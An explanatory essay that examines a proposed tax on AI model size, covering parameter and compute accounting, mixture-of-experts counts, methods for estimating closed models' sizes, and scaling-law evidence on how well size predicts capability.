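# Parameter count as a measure of dangerous AI capability, and how exact a tax on model size must be

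## The proposal to tax AI models by size

A tax on model size is a proposed charge on companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which would rise with the number of adjustable values in the system. Its supporters want to slow the development of dangerous AI. They expect dangerous systems to be very large, so they think a high enough tax would make them too expensive to train while keeping small, useful systems cheap.

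Most people who want to tax AI have other aims and other tax bases. Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed* describes a "compute tax" on the computing power behind AI as a once-fringe idea that has reached the mainstream. Its supporters hope to offset job losses, slow automation or raise revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, propose a surcharge on each use of a model to protect governments' tax income. The idea of taxing data is older, and a lecture in Marquette Today's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (2025) dates it back 15 years or more. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, catalogues levies on data centres, chips, data and AI products, none of them based on model size. The tax on AI chips that the computer scientist Tanel Tammet suggests in Äripäev's *Eesti teadlased* (2026) is closer in purpose to a tax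 on model size. He and a colleague call there for slower development of the most capable systems but no limits on the wider use of AI.

*Data Taxation* proposes including model size in the tax base and gives a formula for doing so. Sammet and Wale wrote it in 2023 for an AI governance hackathon run by the research group Apart Research, where the brief was to find policies that would slow progress towards artificial general intelligence.

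### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns a text into a prediction of what comes next. The constants in that chain are the model's parameters. They start as random numbers. Training compares the model's predictions with how real texts continue and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. From here on, "size" means the number of parameters, N. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million. Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, send each piece of text through only part of the network. The parameters in that part are the active parameters, and there can be far fewer of them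 than the total.

A model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters of English per token. Plain English text takes about one byte per character, so a token is roughly four bytes. Training tokens are the tokens a model processes during training, and a text processed three times counts three times.

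Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Brown and colleagues explain how to estimate it. On the way forward through the network, each token costs one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, which makes two operations. Working back through the network, to find out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again. That brings the total to six, and for a standard model, in which every parameter is active:

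C ≈ 6 × N × T

where C is training compute and T the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, six times 174.6 billion parameters times 300 billion tokens comes to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate leaves out one component of the network, the attention mechanism, which typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total in models of this kind. Running a finished model also takes operations, especially if the model produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. These are its inference compute, and they play no part in Sammet and Wale's formula.

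### What the tax is meant to prevent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Researchers disagree about the exact threshold, and Sammet and Wale use the term without defining it. They worry about existential risk, the risk that such systems cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

The tax is easier to judge in terms of dangerous capabilities, a narrower concept than AGI. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm or substantially help someone cause it, such as carrying out advanced cyber attacks or automating AI research. A model could have such a capability without being AGI, since it could break into well-defended computer networks and still fail at much of what an office worker does. One can also test a particular model for a dangerous capability, which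 is hard to do for AGI.

Sammet and Wale call their levy a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. Such a tax charges whoever causes a harm for the damage it does to others. Suppose a factory saves $50 by dumping a tonne of waste into a river, and the waste does $80 of damage to people downstream. The factory will dump the waste because it doesn't pay for the damage. A tax of $80 per tonne would stop it. Another factory that saves $200 per tonne would keep dumping and pay the tax, and on the textbook view it should, since the saving exceeds the damage. Carbon taxes work this way, and Sammet and Wale cite Denmark's as a precedent.

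Their tax is only loosely Pigouvian. The rate of a textbook Pigouvian tax is based on an estimate of the damage, which they don't make. They instead pick a fee they expect to be painful and work backwards to the rate. They want something closer to a ban, with a fee so high that nobody finds the most dangerous training runs worth paying for.

### The formula

The obvious way to tax data would be a flat fee per byte. Sammet and Wale reject it because it would fall on the wrong people. Someone who wanted to find the most common English words on the internet would owe a fortune for a project with no bearing on AGI, and researchers in medical imaging and genomics also work with huge datasets. So they multiply the amount of data by the number of parameters, on the thought that large general models have a lot of both. Anyone who trains a model, or trains an existing one further, would owe

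Tax = Φ(P, D_final) − Φ(P, D_initial)

with

Φ(P, D) = max[f1(P) · f2(D) · γ − cap, 0]

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the number of parameters in the final model (the same quantity as N above).
- D_initial is the amount of data, in bytes, that the model had already gone through before this round of training. It is zero for a model that starts from scratch.
- D_final is the amount it has gone through afterwards.
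- f1 and f2 are functions that fix how steeply the fee rises with parameters and with data. Sammet and Wale choose the simplest possibility, f(x) = x, for both.
- γ (gamma) is the rate, which converts the product into money. It can differ between text, images and other kinds of data.
- cap is, despite its name, an exemption: a sum of money below which nothing is due.
- Φ (phi) is the total fee attached to a model in a given state of training.

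Because the tax is the difference in Φ before and after training, a developer can't save money by training in instalments. With an exemption of $1 million, a developer owes $0.2 million for training a model all at once if the product of parameters, data and rate comes to $1.2 million. If the developer trains it in two equal halves, the first half brings the product to $0.6 million, which is under the exemption, so Φ stays at zero and no tax is due. The second half raises Φ to $0.2 million, so the total tax is the same. This works only if the tax office knows about the first half, because each half would be tax-free if treated as a fresh start. Sammet and Wale say that with linear functions it is enough to look at the new data in each round, but that is true only when the exemption is zero or the model has already passed it. Otherwise, the authorities also need the model's training history.

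They work two examples with the exemption at zero. For the first, which they label ChatGPT, they take the figures for GPT-3: 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes (TB) of text. They decide that such a model should pay $1 billion, which they put at 200 times the cost of the training run (so about $5 million for the run). Then

γ = $10⁹ ÷ (175 × 10⁹ × 45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars per parameter-byte.

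The second example is Cancer-Net SCb, a program that detects skin cancer in photographs. It has 800,000 parameters, and its training images fill 7.2 gigabytes (GB). At the same rate, the tax on it is 800,000 × 7.2 × 10⁹ × 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 73 cents.

GPT-3 has about 219,000 times as many parameters as the skin-cancer program and, on these figures, 6,250 times as much data. The fee depends on the product of the two, so GPT-3's is about 1.4 billion times as high. The fee would be about $160,000 for a model as big as GPT-3 that trained only on the 7.2 GB, and about $4,600 for the skin-cancer program if it trained on all 45 TB.

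### Almost a tax on compute

With linear functions and no exemption, the fee is proportional to parameters times data. So is training compute. Putting four bytes per token into the formula gives

Tax = γ × P × 4T = γ × (4/6) × C ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ dollars × C

which is a flat charge of about $85 million for every 10²⁴ FLOP. The version of the tax that Sammet and Wale prefer is therefore very nearly a tax on training compute. A developer who halves the number of parameters and doubles the number of tokens pays exactly the same.

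The two taxes differ in some cases. Compute depends on active parameters, while P counts all of them, so the developer of a mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters on each token would pay ten times as much per operation as the developer of a standard model. Brown and colleagues' table of training runs includes a mild case of this, Google's T5, which has a two-part design in which each token passes through only half of the parameters. Repeating data has the opposite effect. If D means the size of the dataset on disk, a developer can train on the same text four times, use four times the compute and owe nothing extra. For the tax to follow compute, D would have to mean the amount of data processed, including repeats.

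That ambiguity has already led to one error, in the worked example. The 45 TB come from a blog post about GPT-3, which Sammet and Wale cite in a footnote. In the paper by Brown and colleagues, 45 TB is the volume of compressed text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, *before* OpenAI filtered it. After filtering, 570 GB remained, or roughly 400 billion tokens. OpenAI then added books, Wikipedia and other web text, and sampled from the mixture unevenly, so that the model saw less than half of the filtered web text and went through Wikipedia more than three times. In all it processed 300 billion tokens, which at four bytes each is 1.2 TB. (The 570 GB for 400 billion tokens works out at only 1.4 bytes per token, presumably because that figure refers to compressed text as well. A tax by the byte would need a rule about compression.)

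So the example overstates the data by a factor of 37.5. At the published rate, OpenAI would have owed about $27 million for the text that GPT-3 processed, a little over five times the cost of the run rather than 200 times. Raising the intended $1 billion from 1.2 TB would require a γ 37.5 times higher, about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ dollars per parameter-byte.

The choice between these two rates matters a great deal for recent models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok-3, more than a thousand times as much as GPT-3. The table applies both rates to that run and some others. The compute figures come from Brown and colleagues for the two versions of GPT-3 and from Epoch AI's estimates for the three later models. The fees are calculated at four bytes per token with all parameters active, and would be higher for a mixture-of-experts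 model.

| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Fee at the published rate (45 TB) | Fee at the corrected rate (300 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small, 125 million parameters | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | $19,000 | $0.7 million |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.14 × 10²³ | $27 million | $1 billion |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $1.8 billion | $67 billion |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $3.2 billion | $121 billion |
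| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | $39 billion | $1.5 trillion |

A very rich company that expected a large enough return might conceivably pay $39 billion. Nobody would pay $1.5 trillion to train one model, and Sammet and Wale use a trillion dollars as their example of an unaffordable fee. One mistaken input therefore turns the tax from a heavy cost into an outright ban. Even if the tax rate stayed the same, the fee on the largest runs would keep rising, because the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

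Another difficulty, shown in the last column, is that GPT-3 Small would owe $0.7 million, though it is tiny by present standards and nobody considers it a threat. Because the cost of a training run is roughly proportional to compute, a linear fee multiplies every project's bill by about the same factor, which is 200 at the corrected rate. Small projects pay less only because they cost less to begin with. Only the exemption can protect them, and the worked examples set it to zero.

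### From a compute tax to a tax on size

To tax size in particular, the legislator has to change f1. Sammet and Wale discuss the options in an appendix. With a quadratic schedule, f1(P) = P², the fee for a model with 400 billion parameters is twice the fee for one with 200 billion parameters and twice the training data, although both take the same compute to train. An exponential schedule is steeper still. Another option is to tax only models above some number of parameters.

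A related forum post, *Cap Model Size for AI Safety*, goes further and proposes a legal limit of "a couple hundred billion parameters", enforced through the software that developers use for training. One can think of such a limit as the steepest possible tax, zero up to the limit and infinite above it.

A steep schedule solves the problem of GPT-3 Small because the fee stays negligible for all harmless models and then climbs very fast where danger is supposed to begin. Sammet and Wale nevertheless prefer a linear schedule, because a steep one requires "much higher levels of certainty" about how big a dangerous model has to be. If someone builds an equally capable model at half the size, a linear fee falls by half, but an exponential fee may almost disappear. A schedule's tolerance is the factor by which the dangerous size can drop below the regulator's estimate before the tax stops deterring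 anyone.

Errors about size matter little under the linear schedule, largely because it hardly singles out size. A legislator who wants to single out size must choose one of the steep schedules, which require an accurate figure for where the danger starts.

### The argument in four premises

Size matters to all these schemes only as a proxy, a measurable thing that stands in for the thing one cares about. Nobody would be harmed by a large number of parameters as such. The case for taxing them depends on a connection between the parameters and the harm, and on what the government knows about that connection. Call the smallest parameter count at which developers can reach a given dangerous capability, with the methods of a given date, the required size, or N*. The argument then has four premises, which the following sections test in turn:

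1. Danger needs size. Below N*, no model has the dangerous capability.
2. The government knows roughly what N* is.
3. N* stays where it is, or it moves slowly enough for the tax to follow.
4. The fee deters developers from training models of size N* or larger, and they cannot avoid it.

If all four hold, a fee that is prohibitive at N* and low well below it stops developers from building the dangerous capability without hindering most other work.

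Sammet and Wale base their claim that a model must be large to be dangerous mainly on the direction the field had taken by 2023. They write that the most promising path to AGI is through ever bigger networks and huge amounts of text. They also compare models with people, who by their figures take in around 120 GB of sensory data a day to train some 100 billion neurons. This support is weak. The large size of a period's most capable models shows that size helps, or that the companies with the most money build large models. It does not show that a smaller model could never do the same, which the case for the tax requires. If a small model can be dangerous, raising the fee on large ones does not reduce that danger.

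The tax proposal gives no value for N*, and its illustration uses "A parameters" without specifying A. This matters little for a linear tax with no exemption, which charges everyone something, but it is a serious problem for an exemption or a steep schedule, because the law would have to specify a number. A number set too high would leave dangerous models nearly untaxed, while one set too low would tax harmless models out of existence. One reader raises the same problem in reply to the proposal to cap model size, pointing out that nobody knows the real limits of what a model of a given size can do. The reader doubts that the earliest models will come within a factor of 10, or even 100, of the most efficient possible.

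That remark also bears on whether N* stays constant. Researchers keep finding better methods and data that let them reach the same capability with less compute or fewer parameters, which is usually called algorithmic progress. Sammet and Wale allow for this by saying that the government should continuously adjust both γ and the exemption. Whether it could do so in time depends on how fast N* falls compared with how fast a legislature or an agency can act, and Sammet and Wale don't estimate either.

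To prevent avoidance, Sammet and Wale would require developers to file a risk analysis stating a model's planned size and the expected amount of data, and to label each model with the data that went into it. Operators of computing clusters would keep simplified logs for at least a year, and disabling the logging would count as tax evasion. An international body similar to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons might supervise national authorities. To stop developers from altering one parameter and declaring the result a new model, Sammet and Wale count a model as new only if its parameters start out random or all equal. They concede that the tax could not be applied to companies that had already trained their large models, and that these companies would gain an advantage over newcomers. Commenters on the report raised other objections, including that developers could move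 their work to a country without the tax.

Records of this kind would establish how large a model is and how much data went into it, but not whether the fee deters developers. That depends on what a developer expects to earn from the model, and a company that believes it is about to build AGI may expect to earn more than any fee it could possibly pay.

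## What a parameter count measures

Anyone who has a model's files can count its parameters exactly. The files list the dimensions of every table of numbers in the network, so counting takes only multiplication and addition. It is harder to decide which parameters a tax should count, and for some recent models that decision changes the total about twentyfold.

GPT-3's parameter count is easy to work out from Brown and colleagues' figures. The network represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers and passes that list through 96 layers in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The attention part has four tables of 12,288 by 12,288 parameters, and the feed-forward part has twice as many parameters as the attention part. Each layer therefore has 12 × 12,288² parameters, about 1.8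 billion, and the 96 layers together have just under 174 billion. The table that turns tokens into lists of numbers adds about 0.6 billion, for a total of 174.6 billion.

### Total and active parameters

GPT-3 uses all of these parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters that sit idle on a given token belong to experts, which are alternative feed-forward networks within a layer. One such model is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI. It is an open-weight model, meaning that the developer has published the parameters. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it has 128 experts, of which four work on any one token together with a shared expert that is always in use. A token passes through such a layer in four steps:

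1. The attention part processes the token as in any other model.
2. A small table of parameters, the router, turns the token's list of numbers into a score for each of the 128 experts.
3. The four experts with the highest scores process the token, and so does the shared expert.
4. The layer adds up the results, with more weight on the experts that scored higher, and passes the sum to the next layer, where another router makes a new selection.

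The next token may need four different experts, so the operator has to keep all the experts in memory. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones. The taxable size therefore differs 20-fold depending on which count the tax uses, and under a quadratic schedule the fee would differ about 400-fold. Gerke's *Large 4* reported 49 billion active parameters when the company previewed the model, which would make the difference in size 21-fold. Under the forum proposal for a limit of a couple of hundred billion parameters, Large 4 would be at about five times the limit if total parameters are counted and about a quarter of it if only active ones are.

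Either definition would distort how developers build models. If the tax counted active parameters, a developer could go from 128 experts to 256, still use four per token, and nearly double the total parameters for almost no extra tax. A tax on total parameters would encourage developers to avoid experts altogether. At a linear rate and with the same data, a standard model with 200 billion parameters would owe a fifth as much as Large 4, even though it needs almost four times as much compute per token.

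A model's total parameter count is easier to establish than its active count. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) gives 6 billion active parameters, or 8 billion including the embedding and output layers, while NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) lists 6.5 billion. Both give a total of 119 billion.

### Precision, shared weights and combined systems

Developers can store each parameter in more or fewer bits. Lautier writes in *Mistral Large 4* that the Large 4 file takes up about 610 GB at four bits per parameter, 302–378 GB at two bits and 233 GB at one bit. The number of parameters stays the same, so compressing the model from four bits to one would cut a tax on file size by more than half and leave a tax on parameters unchanged. Compression may well make the model worse, though Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of the loss for these versions. Mistral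 AI warns in its *Mistral Small 4* collection that the four-bit version of that model will do less well on long texts than the eight-bit one.

Some parameters are used more than once. Many models use a single table both to read tokens in and to choose the next token, and a sensible count includes it once. A designer could also send each token through the same layers several times, which multiplies the compute without adding parameters. A steep tax on size would encourage this reuse.

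Many products also combine several networks. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists 675 billion parameters, including 2.5 billion for a vision encoder, which converts images into a form the language model can process. That total leaves out a separate draft model, which Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* includes in its setup instructions. The draft model proposes the next three tokens, and the large model checks all three in one pass. This makes the system faster but no more capable, so leaving the draft model out of the count matters little. But a developer could build one system from several models, each small enough to be exempt, and pass work between them. The law would need a rule for when separate models count as one.

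### What the number limits

A model's parameters must store everything it can recall without looking it up, and their capacity is limited. Researchers measure that capacity in bits. One bit can answer a yes-or-no question, and nine bits can identify one of about 500 possibilities, roughly enough to give the founding year of an institution less than five centuries old.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on artificial facts of the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), so that they could calculate how many bits there were to learn. The models stored two bits per parameter, even when each parameter took up only eight bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

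In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters on random sequences. These contain no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise them. As the dataset grew, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

A third measurement was much lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with six very small networks, the smallest of which held fewer than 5,000 bits, and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. This is how much the networks did store, and the paper doesn't claim that such networks could store no more. All three studies found that capacity rises in proportion to size, but the number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the network and on what it has to learn.

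At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, Large 4 has room for about 260 to 470 GB of facts. If the model were full, its 233 GB one-bit version could not hold them all.

The limit applies to facts much more than to methods. The rule for long multiplication is short and works for any number of problems, while a list of founding years grows with every entry. The limit also applies only to what the model itself stores, since a model connected to a search engine can look up the rest. Some dangerous capabilities depend more on stored facts than others.

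### Estimating size from obscure facts

If storing facts takes up parameters, the number of obscure facts a model can recall should indicate its size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used this idea to build a test of 1,400 questions, split evenly into seven tiers of obscurity. (This is Bojie Li of Pine AI, not Allen-Zhu's co-author.) GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions, and most of the harder ones come from Wikidata, an open database, and from publication records. For these, a model might have to say when a little-known museum opened, or name a rarely cited computer scientist's research field and one paper, colleague or institution connected with that person.

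Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing size. Tier 1 contains questions that a model with half a billion parameters could answer. For tier 5, the smallest model that answered correctly had a trillion parameters, and none of the six got the tier 7 questions right. Li dropped questions that a smaller model answered and a larger one missed, and later removed 89 more, mostly because they contained ambiguous names. A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

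The next step was to test 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fit a line to the scores. Li gives the slope, and the published estimates imply the constant:

score in % ≈ 24 + 15.9 × log₁₀(N in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). The way Li selected the questions may explain some of that, because Li kept questions on which larger models beat smaller ones, but Li used only five of the 93 models to select them.

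Solving the equation for size gives an estimate for a model whose size is unknown. A one-point change in the score changes that estimate by about 16%, so small errors in the score become large errors in size. Li tested the method by leaving out each model in turn and estimating its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% interval extends 3.2-fold in either direction, so its upper end is ten times its lower end. Some errors were larger still, as when Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, was estimated at about 490 billion, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

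For the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the sample, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). That fits the idea that a model stores facts across all its experts, including those that are not active for a given token. A tax meant to track stored knowledge should therefore count total parameters.

Li also tested whether newer models fit more facts into the same number of parameters, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, but the gain is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.04 to +0.33). On reasoning tests, capability density doubles about every 3.5 months, according to the estimate Li uses, meaning that a model needs half as many parameters to match the same reference model. At that pace, scores for facts would have risen by 1.29 points a month,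 which is far above the 95% interval.

This evidence doesn't rule out slower progress. At 0.33 points a month, the model size needed for a given score would fall by a factor of about 1.8 each year. Li's conclusion that factual capacity "does not compress" is stronger than the evidence supports.

Refusals are the main weakness of the size estimates. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On Li's line, that difference would make the newer model 22 times smaller. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older model, so Li attributes most of the gap to refusals and treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

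The study is also a preprint by a single author, who specified and reviewed the work while an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper. The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, which inflated small models' scores, and that about a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After Li corrected both faults, the estimates fell to 4.7 trillion and 1.6 trillion. For Opus 4.6, the correction was as large as the 90% interval allows for.

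### Sizing a closed model

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so an outside assessor has to rely on indirect evidence of this kind. These are some of the current estimates by Li:

| Model | Score | Estimated size | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
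| Claude Opus 4.6 (with reasoning) | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

The last figure is probably far too low, because the later Opus models refuse more often. The highest figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated beyond the largest open-weight models in the calibration, which have 1 to 1.6 trillion parameters.

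Estimates this rough are precise enough to distinguish a model with 50 billion parameters from one with 5 trillion, but not to determine who owes a tax. If the exemption ended at one trillion parameters, the threshold would fall within the 90% interval for 28 of the 33 models in Li's main table.

A tax would also give developers a reason to manipulate the test. A developer who wanted a model to look small could train it to refuse obscure questions. Making a small model look large would also be easy, because it could memorize the answers. If each answer takes about nine bits, all 1,400 take about 12,600 bits, which about 6,300 parameters can store at two bits each. Correct answers alone are therefore almost no evidence of size. The estimate relies on the tendency of models that learned these facts in the ordinary way to have learned many others like them. Li writes that the questions should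 stay private to avoid contamination, but the paper also announces the release of the full set, and Stanford AIMS's *IKP* offers the responses item by item.

The usual alternative is to estimate the count from prices and speed. To produce a token, a chip must read the active parameters from memory, so on the same hardware a faster model probably has fewer of them. The price gives a rough idea of the operator's costs. Li says such estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know the hardware, the numerical precision or how many requests the operator handles at once.

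Inferring a model's size from its price can mislead. Mistral AI charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4 and $0.60 for Small 4, a ratio of 3.5, but Large 4 has almost nine times as many parameters, whether total or active. Li suggests combining the two methods. That could narrow the range, although prices and speed depend more on active parameters, while recall depends more on total parameters.

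Comparing mistakes can also help tell whether two products are the same model. Models trained independently almost never give the same wrong answer about an obscure fact. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so on 56% of the questions that both got wrong, which suggests that they are one set of parameters sold under two names. If so, a tax on training should charge for those parameters once. Li warns that many of these comparisons rest on a few dozen shared mistakes or fewer.

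A tax authority with access to the weights would need none of this. It could read the dimensions of each table from the files and add up the total within minutes, without running the model. It would still need rules for the doubtful cases above and for when to count the parameters. Sammet and Wale's formula uses the size of the final model, so a developer could train a large network, delete part of it at the end and pay tax only on the remainder.

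The authority would also have to make sure that the files it counted belong to the model the company sells. This can be in doubt even for open-weight models. Li cites a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published weights.

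## How well size predicts general capability

Knowing a model's exact size is useful for a tax only if larger models are generally more capable. Within one family, they usually are. GPT-3, for example, did better on most tests than the seven smaller versions OpenAI trained alongside it. A tax would also require ranking models from different companies, which is harder because they are built with different data and methods. A fair comparison uses models of about the same date, because methods improve.

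### The scaling law

Researchers can predict a model's loss, one measure of its quality (lower is better), before training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. At a loss of 2, the model typically assigns the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

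Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is size and D is the number of training tokens (T in the compute formula above). E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

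DeepMind researchers used Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, as their test case. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which has a quarter as many parameters, on nearly five times as much text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
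| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Measured score on MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher is predicted to have a loss 0.03 lower because of its extra parameters, but 0.09 higher because it was trained on less text. As predicted, Chinchilla did better on real tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored higher than Gopher in 51 subjects and lower in four. It even recalled more facts, although recall depends on size more than most abilities do. On a trivia test called Natural Questions, it answered 31.5% of the questions, against Gopher's 24.5%. Gopher had room for more facts but hadn't seen enough text to fill it. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla, with four times as much data, may have seen more of the test material during training, and that they have only this one pair of large models to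 compare.

Sammet and Wale's linear fee would be 14% lower for Gopher than for Chinchilla, but their quadratic fee would be 3.4 times as high for Gopher, even though it is the worse model.

Developers had built such oversized models partly because of an earlier scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the disagreement to Kaplan's group experimenting on very small models and leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count. The choice of which parameters to count thus affected the size of the models that companies built.

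If every developer followed the newer rule, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter, size would rise with the square root of compute, and ranking models by size or by compute would give the same order. Many developers deliberately don't follow it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule minimises loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model. A company that expects millions of users will often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests, because each answer then costs less.

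### What later fits changed

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the formula's constants using 240 of the data points, which they recovered from a published chart. They found that Hoffmann's group had stopped the fitting procedure too early and had made the predictions worse by rounding the constants. The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97. Chinchilla, the smaller model, still has the lower predicted loss, but by less than half the original margin.

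The correction matters more for estimating how small a model could be and still match Chinchilla's loss, which bears directly on the tax. By the new constants, a model with 35 billion parameters would need about 3.6 trillion tokens and 1.3 times Chinchilla's compute. One with 20 billion would need about 16 trillion tokens and 3.3 times the compute. One with 10.7 billion or fewer could not match the loss however much text it was trained on. The original constants put that limit at 2.9 billion.

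So the scaling law supports a version of the first premise. With fixed methods, a model below a certain size can't reach a given loss, however much text it is trained on. But for a model whose loss is already known, two fits to largely the same experiments give minimum sizes that differ by a factor of almost four.

Predictions for larger models are even less certain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and found other constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run in each set, these fits differed 14-fold to 146-fold in the compute they predicted for reaching the same loss. The standard procedure's failure to find the best fit explains only some of this spread. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still disagreed 75-fold.

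Even an accurate loss forecast would not be enough to tell what a model can do, so forecasters usually also fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy on a particular task. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes this step. A large improvement in loss changes accuracy almost not at all on the flat parts of the curve, while a small one changes it a lot on the steep part. On a few tests, larger models do worse than smaller ones.

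### What can replace parameters

More training text is the substitute with the cleanest evidence, because Gopher and Chinchilla had similar designs and nearly equal compute. The effect is harder to find across models from different developers. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on stories in which a character holds a mistaken belief, such as where an object is after someone has moved it. When the study used size, training tokens and instruction tuning (extra training in following requests) to predict accuracy, only size had a significant effect, with about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Even so, the best model had 13 billion parameters and beat one from the same family with 32 billion. The lack of a significant effect from training tokens is weak evidence against the value of more text, because the models also differ in data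 quality and much else.

Inference compute can replace parameters too. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics for school pupils. They let a small model revise its answers several times, or write many answers from which a second model picked the best. For the same total compute, the small model could beat one about 14 times its size on problems that it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, adding parameters worked better. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that enough inference compute can make models "perform like they were 10 times bigger" (openparliament.ca), but added that it is never that simple and offered no measurement.

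*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 current models on the 2026 editions of six Japanese exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. Every model with an adjustable reasoning setting scored higher at its maximum setting than at its minimum. But five of the open-weight models sometimes reasoned until they reached the length limit and gave no answer.

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues distilled a teacher with 671 billion parameters into a student with 32 billion. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with the teacher's 79.8%. When they trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by trial and error, without a teacher, it solved only 47.0%. A student about a twentieth of the teacher's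 size can therefore learn most of the teacher's skill at these problems.

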